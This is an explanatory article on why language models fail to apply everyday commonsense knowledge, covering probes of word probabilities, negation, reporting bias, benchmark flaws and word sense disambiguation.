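# Everyday knowledge that language models fail to apply

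## What commonsense knowledge is and what it means to fail to apply it

Commonsense knowledge is what nearly every adult in a community knows and leaves unsaid, such as that people have to be awake to eat. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots like ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text and state most of this knowledge correctly when asked directly. But they have failed to apply it, sometimes on questions that most adults find trivial.

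An early case comes from reading tests. A person who can answer "Which direction did Romans use to drift through the Rhine?" can still answer it when "way" replaces "direction". Lin, Miao and colleagues (2020), in *Commonsense knowledge adversarial dataset that challenges ELECTRA*, made replacements of this kind in a standard reading test, and the accuracy of ELECTRA, then a leading system, dropped from 88% to 22%. Six years later, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would have left the car at home.

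ELECTRA and current models are very different systems. ELECTRA had at most 335 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and in the reading test it only marked an answer in a passage. Current models do expert mathematics and write software, and *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) starts from that contrast. A wrong answer about a car wash is therefore very weak evidence of a model's general ability. It may show how the model stores or uses everyday knowledge, but only once other explanations have been ruled out.

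### Definitions and kinds

No definition of common sense settles every case. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, describes it as the basic ability, shared by nearly all people, to perceive, understand and judge things. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020) repeats that wording and adds that, outside psychology, there is no official definition broad enough to cite. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) says an abstract criterion is hard to write because people's experiences vary widely and what counts as common depends heavily on the setting.

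A more workable definition separates common sense from what people look up or learn at school, which Do, Li and colleagues (2024) call "referenced knowledge" in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* They turned earlier definitions into a list of yes-or-no features and checked which ones distinguished the two kinds of knowledge. The features that mattered most were whether people can gain the knowledge from their own experience and whether it rests only on mutual belief. By this standard, "Mountains are high" is common sense but "Washington, D.C. is the capital of the US" is not, although nearly every American adult knows both.

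People usually leave common sense unsaid, so a model that learns from text has to pick up much of it from sentences that take it for granted. Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, a long project to write common sense down by hand, observed in 1995 that stating such facts to another person would probably confuse or insult that person, and that even children's encyclopedias leave these facts out. One example that Do and colleagues quote from Lenat is that noses are usually visible and hearts are not.

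Researchers have tested several kinds of everyday knowledge. Knowledge of word meaning includes which sense a word has in a sentence (a house that passes laws is not a dwelling) and which other words could replace it. Physical knowledge covers the properties of things and what people can do with them. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) gives the example that a car is heavier than an apple. Another example is that a slotted spoon will not carry water. Knowledge about quantities, such as how many fingers a person has, is a small class. Knowledge about events and causes is a much larger one, and includes what follows from what (if you knock over a glass, the liquid spills) and how long things take (an egg cooks faster than a cake bakes).

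Commonsense knowledge also covers other people's minds. Adults expect a present to please the person who receives it, and they expect someone who did not see the keys being moved to look for them in the old place. Some common sense holds only within a culture. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023) describes all commonsense knowledge as the product of years of socialisation in a particular culture, so a question about manners or mealtimes can have different right answers in different countries.

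These headings group questions by topic, but they probably don't correspond to separate abilities inside a model. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 models on four well-known commonsense benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with agreed answers) and on eight other tasks that call for everyday knowledge. If social knowledge were a distinct ability, scores on a benchmark of social questions should predict scores on social tasks better than other benchmarks do. They found little evidence of such a pattern.

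### What a language model learns

Nearly all the systems discussed here are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a representation of each token that includes information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. Its training begins with pretraining, which uses ordinary text and has no particular task in view. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main forms of pretraining.

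In masked-word training, a program hides roughly 15% of the tokens in the text and the network learns to fill the gaps from the words on both sides. BERT is the best-known model of this type. (ELECTRA learned a variant: a second network swapped some words for substitutes, and ELECTRA learned to spot them.) In next-word training, the network has only the preceding words to go on. Given "The boy ate the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. The GPT models learn this way. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, and its logarithm, the log-probability, is therefore a sum:

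$$\log p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the parameters to make this sum as large as possible over the training text. Anyone with access to the probabilities can compute the sum for two new sentences, and the difference shows which sentence the model assigns a higher probability to and by how much.

Neither exercise targets common sense directly, but a network that has learned how water behaves will better predict the word after "she knocked over her glass and the water". Van Duijn and colleagues note that filling gaps eventually forces a model to learn grammar, meaning and even some of the logic of the world.

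Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on examples of a particular task, for instance passages with questions and marked answers. A few thousand examples are often enough, and fine-tuning takes minutes or hours, whereas pretraining takes weeks or months. Lin and colleagues used a fine-tuned ELECTRA. Large next-word models made it possible to skip this training and use prompting instead. The user describes the task in words, and the model continues the text with no change to its parameters. The prompt may include a few solved examples. If it includes none, and the model has had no training on that task, the test is zero-shot.

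Many recent models also write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This extended reasoning, also called "thinking" or "chain of thought", gives a transformer more computation to spend on the question. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical results showing that a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, but that each token it writes before answering extends what it can work out. Their most telling example, which involves no written reasoning, uses an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation a chosen number of times. The model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who had to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. With the same parameters throughout, it preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct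 answer, "glow sticks", after more.

### Four explanations of a wrong answer

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies such errors first by type of reasoning and then by type of failure. The types of reasoning are embodied reasoning about the physical world, informal reasoning by intuition (including about other people's minds and social norms), and formal reasoning in logic and mathematics. A fundamental failure comes from a model's design or training and affects many tasks, a limitation is specific to one field of application, and a robustness problem appears when a model answers well but fails when someone rewords the question. ELECTRA's trouble with synonyms looks like a robustness problem. The survey counts gaps in physical common sense as fundamental because models learn from text and never handle physical objects.

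This scheme shows where failures turn up and how far they spread, though much of the evidence behind it concerns models from 2025 or earlier. It gives less help with the cause of a particular wrong answer. Take an invented question:

*Ana is taking a tub of ice cream to a friend across town on a hot afternoon. The bus takes an hour and costs 2 euros. A taxi takes ten minutes and costs 12 euros. Which should she take?*

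The answer key has "taxi". A model answers "bus".

If models learn everyday facts even roughly as well as encyclopedic ones, a gap in training is not the most likely reason for a large current model to overlook that ice cream melts within an hour in the heat. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by giving them the text leading up to each one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts. This figure applies only loosely to everyday knowledge, which is seldom found in one sentence of an encyclopedia.

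The knowledge could instead be stored but not retrieved. The model would complete "after an hour in the sun the ice cream had" with "melted", yet fail to recall that fact when answering a question full of fares and travel times. Calderon and colleagues found that the same leading models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when ordinary questions replaced the original passage. Across the models tested, extended reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly accessible. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested a smaller aid, giving models the first token of the correct answer. This corrected about 60% of the failures that extended reasoning could also correct, and 27–34% of the rest. Because the first token gives away part of the answer, the difference between those rates is better evidence than either rate alone.

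A model may also retrieve the knowledge but give more weight to something else in the question. It might mention that the ice cream will melt and still recommend the bus because it saves ten euros. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, quotes an actual response in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of having to drive the car into the wash, then chose walking. Wu and colleagues gathered many responses that acknowledged an obstacle but went along with an impossible request anyway. When they asked four of the models about the obstacle without the original task, the models got it right in more than 90% of these cases, which is strong evidence that the fact was available to them. The experiment left out cases in which the first response never mentioned the obstacle, so it provides no evidence about those.

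Outweighing and failed retrieval are easy to confuse. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, attributes errors of the car-wash type to a failure to activate knowledge in context. That description fits both a model that never retrieved the relevant fact and one that retrieved it but gave more weight to the short distance.

The test may also be faulty. Ana may own a cool bag. Many adults would risk the bus, and if half of them would, the answer key records only a preference. Some test items don't measure common sense at all. Do and colleagues estimated that 27% of the items in CommonsenseQA, a widely used benchmark, and 56% of those in its successor required referenced knowledge instead, give or take about ten percentage points. The four models they tested scored 4 to 7 points lower on the items that did require common sense, so including the other items overstated the models' common sense.

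The form of a question can have the opposite effect. Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability being studied, such as confusing instructions that cause a small child to fail. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities. Models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A small model that gets Ana's question wrong may therefore be failing because of the format.

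Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers are too quick to conclude from a model's failure that it lacks the relevant knowledge. They distinguish performance, which is how well behaviour meets some standard, from competence, which is the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Psychologists who study people accept that either can occur without the other. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models readily doubt that a right answer shows competence, but much less often doubt that a wrong answer shows a lack of it.

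### What each kind of study can show

Ana's question can also help compare the methods. A probe compares the log-probabilities that the model assigns to two statements, such as "The ice cream melted in the sun" and "The ice cream froze in the sun", without asking the question. A clear preference for the true statement is evidence that the model has the knowledge, but it does not show that the model would use it when planning a journey.

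A benchmark scores many models on hundreds or thousands of questions. The scores are good for comparing models but poor for diagnosing their errors, because a single percentage combines errors that have different causes. Replacing words with synonyms is a more specific test. If a model's answer changes when "cab" replaces "taxi", the model depended on the wording.

Trick questions can prove that a failure exists but not how common it is, because people write or select them to make models fail. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their 1,145 items. They kept the ones that a strong model got wrong, and they do not offer the results as an estimate of errors in everyday use.

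A paired experiment makes one small edit that reverses the right answer. If Ana carries biscuits instead, the bus becomes the sensible choice. A model that recommends the taxi both times would have answered the original question correctly merely by favouring the faster option, so only a change of answer shows that the cargo made a difference. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the car wash, where "drive" may come from a model that considers the car or from one that treats driving as the safe reply.

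None of these methods will reveal a bad answer key. To find one, someone has to ask people the question, with the same wording and two options, and count how many would take the taxi.

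## Probes that read stored knowledge from word probabilities

In the simplest kind of probe, a researcher gives a pretrained model part of a sentence and records the probabilities of possible continuations. Because the model gets no training on the task, any preference it shows comes from pretraining. Between 2019 and 2021, probes supplied much of the evidence that language models lacked everyday knowledge, though those models were far smaller than current ones.

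### From probabilities to a score

Take the sentence "The best tool for serving soup is a (blank)". A strict probe counts the model as correct only if the right word is the most probable in the whole vocabulary. A more lenient one compares a few candidates, here "ladle" and "knife". Suppose a model produces these invented probabilities:

| Text before the blank | "knife" | "ladle" |
|---|---|---|
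| The best tool for serving soup is a | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| The best tool is a | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| The best tool for slicing bread is a | 0.2 | 0.00002 |

"Knife" wins in the first row, so a simple probe would record an error. But the second row shows that "knife" was far more likely to begin with, because people write about knives much more often than about ladles. Mentioning soup only doubled the probability of "knife", whereas it multiplied the probability of "ladle" by 300. A corrected score takes this into account by subtracting the log-probability of the word $y$ in a neutral context:

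$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid\text{full context})-\log p(y\mid\text{neutral context})$$

With natural logarithms, "knife" now scores 0.7 and "ladle" 5.7. The model already associated soup with ladles, but the frequency of the word "knife" hid that association.

Another way to control for word frequency is to compare the probability of the same word in different contexts. In the table, "ladle" is 150 times as likely after soup as after bread, while "knife" is 50 times as likely after bread as after soup. Each comparison involves only one word, so it doesn't matter how common that word is in general.

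The whole-sentence version uses the sum of log-probabilities from the previous section. Suppose a model gives "The stone sank in the pond" a total of −21.4 and "The stone floated in the pond" a total of −24.0. The difference of 2.6 means that the first sentence is about 13 times as likely. Longer sentences usually get lower totals because each extra token adds a negative number, so many studies divide by the number of tokens. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a test of Romanian grammar, also corrects for word frequency. It subtracts the log-probability expected from the words' frequencies alone, then divides by length. A masked-word model like BERT doesn't produce the sum directly, so researchers usually hide one word at a time and add up the log-probabilities of the hidden words.

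Careful pairing also matters. The method comes from research on grammar. BLiMP, a well-known collection in that field, has 67,000 sentence pairs, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). When the grammatical sentence in such a pair has a high log-probability, the ungrammatical one tends to as well. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) found that this correlation weakens as the two sentences differ more in meaning. A loosely matched pair can therefore produce a large difference in log-probability that is unrelated to the knowledge being tested.

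### What the early probes found

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, one of the first large probes, which turns facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences. Its commonsense part covers 11,458 facts of 16 kinds, such as what things are for and what they can do. The facts come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that grew out of sentences written by volunteers. For each fact, the researchers hid one word of a volunteer's sentence, and the model had to rank that word first among about 21,000. BERT-large, the bigger of the two standard versions of BERT, did so for 19.2% of the facts. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would have scored 4.8%.

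Many of the answers counted as errors in BERT-large's 19.2% score were reasonable. For "Birds have (blank)", it ranked "wings" first, while the answer key had "feathers". For "A pond is for (blank)", it ranked "swimming" above "fish". Other answers were wrong, such as rating a joke more likely to make you want to cry or die (18% each) than laugh (14%). Petroni and colleagues noted that rewording the sentence for a fact could raise or lower the score, and concluded that LAMA gives a lower bound on the knowledge a model stores.

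Negation caused much clearer trouble. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested BERT on sentences from experiments on how people process language. One set has 72 simple items about categories, such as "A robin is a (blank)", with "bird" and "tree" as the candidates. BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in every affirmative item, but it preferred the false ending in every negated one. For example, it still preferred "bird" after "A robin is not a (blank)". People briefly show a similar effect. In the original 1983 experiment, an electrical brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds into reading a word also failed to adjust to "not".

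Ettinger also tested BERT on a few negated sentences that someone might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very (blank)", with "easy" and "difficult" as the candidates. BERT-large preferred the true ending in all of them, though there were too few to support a strong conclusion. Ettinger guesses that such statements appear more often in the training text.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested negation on a much larger scale by adding "not" to LAMA's sentences. On the ConceptNet part, BERT-large's first choice was the same with and without "not" in 31% of the pairs. It gave "fly" a probability of about 61% after "Birds can" and 74% after "Birds cannot". They also put a misleading word in front of the sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can (blank)", which changed the first choice to "talk". For this test they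 used only sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly, 146 of them from ConceptNet. It got 52% of these wrong after a random word and 83% wrong after a word that it had already ranked highly. People don't write like this, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary text, but it shows that one nearby word could easily displace a fact that the model had just supplied.

Models had similar trouble with quantities. *Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced NumerSense, a test of 1,131 sentences with a hidden number word, such as "Ants have (blank) legs". The model had to rank only twelve number words. BERT-large put the right one first in 38% of the sentences and RoBERTa-large, a model of the same design with more training data, in 46%. On a sample of 300 sentences, the majority answer of three people, who looked nothing up, was right 90% of the time. Adding adjectives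 that don't change the answer, such as "round" before "wheels", lowered the models' scores. RoBERTa-large fell to 36% on a larger set that included these versions.

The title refers to BERT-large's answer that birds have four legs. To find out where "four" came from, the researchers replaced the animal with 1,000 random words in the sentence "A (random word) usually has (blank) legs". BERT-large gave "four" an average probability of 39%, compared with 18% for "two". "Four" was its default answer in sentences about legs, and mentioning a bird did not shift the probabilities enough to change it.

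*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) tested language models on eight skills, several of which depend on everyday knowledge. The models did worst at judging how often something is true. For example, they had to complete "A chicken (blank) has horns" with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always". Pretrained models scored between 10% and 22%, while random guessing would score 20%. Fine-tuning raised the best score to 57%, but a simple network without this pretraining reached 56%, so the pretrained models probably had little relevant knowledge to begin with. Two of the researchers took the test and averaged 91%.

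Results for physical size were more mixed. RoBERTa-large chose correctly between "larger" and "smaller" for 84% of object pairs, while the other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. RoBERTa-large also compared people's ages with 98% accuracy, but this fell to 12% when the researchers put numbers that looked like ages where the sentence called for birth years. It had apparently compared the numbers and ignored the word "born", which reverses the answer.

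In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) tested what language models know about the properties and uses of objects. They trained classifiers on top of the models, so this was not strictly a probe of word probabilities. BERT matched objects with their uses about as well as a person did. It was worse at inferring a property from a use, for example that something you can plug in needs electricity.

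The size of the gap between BERT and the person depends on how the scores are averaged. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false matches. When every property counts equally, BERT scores 0.25, slightly below random guessing, and the person scores 0.67. When all the individual judgements are pooled, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.37 and 0.40. The human scores also come from one expert who judged 50 examples. Forbes and colleagues concluded that only new designs, not more data, would give models this kind of reasoning. That conclusion looks too strong even on the evidence of the time, since RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT and about ten times the training data, did far better on object sizes.

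### Reporting bias

The most common explanation for these failures is reporting bias. People seldom write down what is obvious, so text over-represents the unusual. For example, a writer is more likely to mention a pencil's color if it is blue than if it is yellow. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out in 2013 that text mentions people murdering more often than it mentions them breathing.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether models inherit this distortion. They used US statistics to estimate how often various actions and events occur in a person's lifetime. They compared these estimates with word counts from a huge collection of text and with the probabilities that models gave to words filling the blank in sentences like "The person is (blank)". They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.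 It was 2.94 for the raw text, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models' estimates were better than the text's for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but worse for others, such as breathing. The models also exaggerated rare events even more than the text did. BERT greatly overestimated how often people die, perhaps because it was trained on Wikipedia, where many articles are about dead people.

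These numbers need careful interpretation because a next-word model is meant to imitate text. If writers rarely mention breathing, a perfect model would also give "breathing" a low probability, even if it had stored the fact that everyone breathes. But imitation does not explain why the models were further from reality than the text was. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found the same kind of amplification for the colours of objects, by 5 to 6% on average. The models' colour probabilities also followed the text more closely than human perception.

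If reporting bias were the main cause, models should fail on facts that people don't write down and succeed on the rest. Several results fit this prediction. People rarely write that a chicken never has horns, that a robin is not a tree, or that plugging something in has to do with electricity. They do write that quitting smoking isn't easy, and BERT handled sentences like that well. Forbes and colleagues found no correlation between BERT's scores and how common the words were, but that doesn't count against reporting bias, because two words can both be common while the link between them stays unwritten.

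Other failures clearly don't come from missing knowledge. BERT-large completed "Birds can" correctly, then changed its answer to "talk" after a one-word hint. RoBERTa-large could compare ages but failed when the numbers looked unusual.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in ordinary text for BERT to learn negation, so they trained one from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The language had 200 subjects and 20 adjectives, and if a subject was good, it was also not bad. The model learned about 90% of the sentences it saw but got only about 20% of the new ones right. After fine-tuning to label sentences as true or false, it got all of them right. So balanced text was not enough to teach this model what "not" does, though results from such a tiny language may not apply to a model that learns from trillions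 of words.

Reporting bias probably explains much of the difficulty with colours, frequencies and unusual negations, but it doesn't explain why a model would ignore a word that appears in the sentence.

### What changed with larger models

The largest model involved in the failures above, GPT-2 XL, had about 1.5 billion parameters. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* tested Gopher, which has 280 billion, and five smaller models trained on the same data. The researchers used four multiple-choice benchmarks but scored them like a probe, taking the answer with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. They then scored the answers again without showing the model the question. If the model still picks the right answer, something other than knowledge about the situation must explain the choice.

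| Benchmark | Random guessing | Smallest model, answers only | Smallest model, with question | Gopher, answers only | Gopher, with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a story continues) | 25 | 25.8 | 28.0 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 48.5 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 71.1 |
| Social IQa (people's feelings and motives) | 33 | 35.5 | 42.0 | 36.3 | 50.2 |
| PIQA (how to do household tasks) | 50 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 73.2 | 80.5 |

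*Accuracy in per cent. The smallest model has 44 million parameters.*

Scale helped, but less than the raw scores suggest. Gopher scored 80.5% on PIQA, but it scored 73.2% even without seeing the question. Seeing the question added about 7 points there, compared with 20 on WinoGrande and 22 on HellaSwag. For the smallest model, it added between 2 and 7 points on each of the four benchmarks.

The researchers also estimated that reaching human level on three of the four benchmarks would take at least 100 trillion parameters. They extrapolated from models that differed only in size, so the estimate has little bearing on current models, whose makers have also changed the data and training.

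*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, by Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), is a more careful test of stored knowledge. Its 4,374 items cover 11 areas of everyday knowledge, and each tests whether a model can match a piece of text with the context that makes it plausible. An item might offer "Tom let go of the balloon" and "Tom let go of the brick" as contexts for "It rose into the air". Because the second sentence stays the same, its frequency does not affect the comparison, as with "ladle" in the table of invented probabilities. The researchers tested 20 openly available models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, using several scoring methods, and collected 12,480 human judgements. All the models did worse than people overall, and the results varied drastically between areas.

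There is little evidence of this kind for the strongest models of 2026, partly because companies don't usually give outsiders the full probabilities. The closest comparison is a study by Calderon and colleagues, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply nearly all the encyclopedic facts, while BERT-large had supplied 32% of those in LAMA. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is so large that LAMA's low scores very probably don't describe current models.

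Negation is harder to judge. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, fails on 100% of sentences about capital cities and 60% of sentences about what something can do. The paper counts a failure whenever the negated continuation is less probable than the affirmative one, even if the model's most probable word is correct. The result also repeats the old finding without extending it to newer models.

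Other recent work looks for the mechanism inside the model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a word such as "not", and *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) uses 350 pairs in each of four languages. The second study averages a model's internal activity separately over the positive and negative sentences, and takes the difference as the model's signal for negation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one-word changes to study physical knowledge, such as replacing "easier" with "harder" so that the other of two objects becomes the right answer. Studies like these can show where in a network the relevant information is, but that location does not show how often the model gets an everyday fact wrong.

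There is better recent evidence for a weakness in judging whether events are possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones. Yet *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that models' internal representations do reflect human judgements of how plausible an event is. If both are right, the knowledge may be present inside the model but show up only imprecisely in its word probabilities, which also reflect style, word frequency and topic. The NumerSense scores on facts such as how many legs a bird has all come from models of 2018 and 2019, so they don't show whether larger models still have trouble with such facts.

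### How much depends on wording and scoring

The main objection to probes is that choices unrelated to common sense can change the result. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, the prompt format and scoring formula changed scores by up to 19%. Talmor and colleagues tried several phrasings for each task and kept the one on which the models did best on average, but still warned that a failure might come from the phrasing. *Life after BERT* (2022), which ran their oLMpics tasks on more models, repeats the warning.

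Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that different ways of expressing the same answer compete with each other, because probabilities must add up to 1. If "computer" is the listed answer and the model puts much of its probability on "PC", then "computer" may lose to a wrong option even though the right idea has more probability overall. They proposed scoring each option by how much more likely the question makes it, the same kind of correction used for "ladle" and "knife" above.

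A later paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), works out when this competition can matter. For a question $x$ and a set of listed answers $L$, it measures the probability lost to synonyms as

$$\text{SFC}(L,x)=\sum_{\ell\in L}\big(P(G_\ell\mid x)-P(\ell\mid x)\big)$$

where $G_\ell$ is the set of all expressions that mean the same as the answer $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself. Nobody can list all the synonyms, but there is a simple safe case. If the total probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two, no synonym could have changed the outcome. In the soup example, "knife" leads "ladle" by 0.001 while 0.993 lies elsewhere, some of it perhaps on "scoop", so competition could easily have decided the result. Had the model given "ladle" 0.6 and "knife" 0.1, only 0.3 would lie elsewhere, less than the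 gap of 0.5, and the answer would be safe. As the title reports, getting models to put more probability on the listed answers does not always make them more accurate, so competition can't be behind every error.

A model can be asked directly which of two sentences is more likely, but Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue that this is not equivalent to measuring the probabilities it assigns to them. To answer the question, the model has to understand the request and report a judgement about the sentences, whereas a probe only needs it to process them. A model could therefore answer wrongly even when it would pass the probe.

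These objections mainly weaken the absolute scores. LAMA's 19.2% is not a reliable measure of the share of everyday facts that BERT knew, and better sentences might well have raised the NumerSense scores too. Comparisons within an item are much more reliable. In Ettinger's robin sentences, the candidates are "bird" and "tree" both with and without "not", so adding "not" should have reversed the model's preference. It never did in any of the items, and neither word frequency nor synonyms can easily explain why.

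Even there, "not" could have narrowed the gap between the two words' probabilities in every sentence and BERT would still have scored 0%, because the score only records which word was more probable. Kassner and Schütze did notice that probabilities were generally somewhat lower in negated sentences, but the drop was too small and too irregular to tell true statements from false ones.

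## Choosing the right meaning of a word in context

The probes in the previous section hid a word and checked what a model would put in its place. Other tests show the word and check whether the model can tell what it means in context. Adults usually do this without noticing, but for computers it is one of the oldest problems in language processing. In *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, Navigli (2026) traces the problem to a 1949 memorandum in which Warren Weaver warned that machines could not translate literary texts word for word.

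### WordNet and the task

To score answers, researchers need a list of each word's possible meanings. For English they usually take it from WordNet, a large lexical database. Its basic unit is the synset, a group of words that can express the same meaning. For example, "battlefield", "battleground" and "field" share a synset, which has its own definition and links to broader terms. A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets, one for each sense. The noun "field" has 17 senses, as Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) show in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*.

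Some word senses in WordNet are very close in meaning. For example, WordNet has one sense of "week" for any seven days in a row and another for a week that starts on Sunday. For a sample of 100 words, Philippov and colleagues counted an average of 4.44 senses per word in WordNet and 3.24 in professional dictionaries.

Word sense disambiguation is the task of identifying a word's sense in a given sentence. One item in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) has the sentence "I heard parts of the building above my head cracking". The options for "building" are a structure with a roof and walls, the act of constructing something, the construction business, and the people inside a building.

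Researchers report the results as an F1 score. It combines precision $P$, the share of a system's answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of all items that it gets right:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A system that answers 80 of 100 items and gets 60 right has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 66.7%. If it answers every item, precision, recall and F1 all equal the percentage of right answers, which is the easiest way to read the scores below.

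Random guessing is too low a baseline, because one sense of a word usually dominates. WordNet lists the most frequent sense first, and a program that always chooses it scores about 65 on the standard English test. That test combines 7,253 items from five earlier competitions.

### From shared words to neural networks

The best-known early method needs nothing but a dictionary. Michael Lesk published it in 1986, and in its simplest form it picks the sense whose definition shares the most words with the sentence, ignoring words like "the" and "of". (Lesk's original version looked for words shared between the definitions of neighbouring words.) If $C$ is the set of words in the sentence and $D_s$ the set of words in the definition of sense $s$, the choice is

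$$\hat{s}=\arg\max_{s}\,|C\cap D_s|$$

Here is how it works for "bank", with two simplified definitions:

| Sentence | "an institution that accepts deposits and lends money" | "sloping land beside a body of water" |
|---|---|---|
| They pulled the canoe out of the water and up the bank. | 0 | 1 ("water") |
| She bought the land with a loan from the bank. | 0 | 1 ("land") |

Lesk's method chooses the right meaning of "bank" in the sentence about the canoe, but it wrongly chooses the riverside meaning in the sentence about the borrower. It counts only identical words, so it misses the connection between "loan" and "lends". The method takes little computation, though, and Lin and colleagues still used it in 2020 to choose synonyms for the reading test that ELECTRA failed.

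Supervised neural systems replace the word count with a comparison they learn from examples. They start from a pretrained model such as BERT, and most of their examples come from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people labelled about 226,000 words with WordNet senses. *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation* (Maru, Conia and colleagues, 2022) describes several designs. BEM converts the word in its sentence and each definition into lists of numbers, then picks the definition whose numbers are most similar to the word's. GlossBERT processes the sentence with one definition at a time and scores how well they fit. ESCHER places all the definitions after the sentence and marks the right one, much as ELECTRA marked an answer in a passage.

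### The items that every system missed

Before neural networks, systems could barely reach 70. Neural systems raised the best scores to between 79 and 83, where they stayed for years. This looked like success because human performance was usually estimated at 80, the highest rate at which people labelling the same text had agreed on WordNet senses. But in 1996, *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources to Disambiguate Word Sense* had reported much lower agreement, with a new set of labels matching SemCor's on only about 57% of the 5,317 words that both covered.

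Maru and colleagues doubted that the systems were close to human level, because they made some errors that no person would make. In a sentence about banks battling a strong wind in the USA, ESCHER took "wind" to mean moving air. In a therapist's sentence that described new clients as "a couple", another leading system took the word to mean "a small indefinite number".

All seven systems studied missed the same 541 items in the standard test. They chose WordNet's first sense for 63% to 80% of these items, although it was right for only 2%. Selecting only items that every system missed exaggerates this contrast, since systems that favour the first sense will seldom all miss an item where it is correct. But they also overused the first sense in the test as a whole, choosing it for 69% to 81% of items, although it was right for 65%.

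An experienced linguist then rechecked 500 of the shared errors and kept the label in only 45% of them, compared with 75% of the other items. The label was wrong in 18% of the shared errors, WordNet had no suitable sense in 14%, and at least one other sense was equally acceptable in 20%, so many of the hardest items were not fair tests.

Maru and colleagues corrected the labels and released two new tests. hardEN consists of the 476 items that all seven systems still missed after the corrections. 42D has 370 items from 42 subject areas, and the right sense for each item is neither first in WordNet nor present in SemCor. ESCHER, the best of the seven, scored 54.1 on 42D and 81.6 on the corrected standard test. All seven systems score 0 on hardEN by definition, so it is useful only for testing other systems.

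Giving rare senses more weight in training did not solve the problem. ESCHER solved a third of hardEN when trained on one computer-generated example of each sense instead of SemCor, but its score on the remaining items fell from 86.8 to 64.3.

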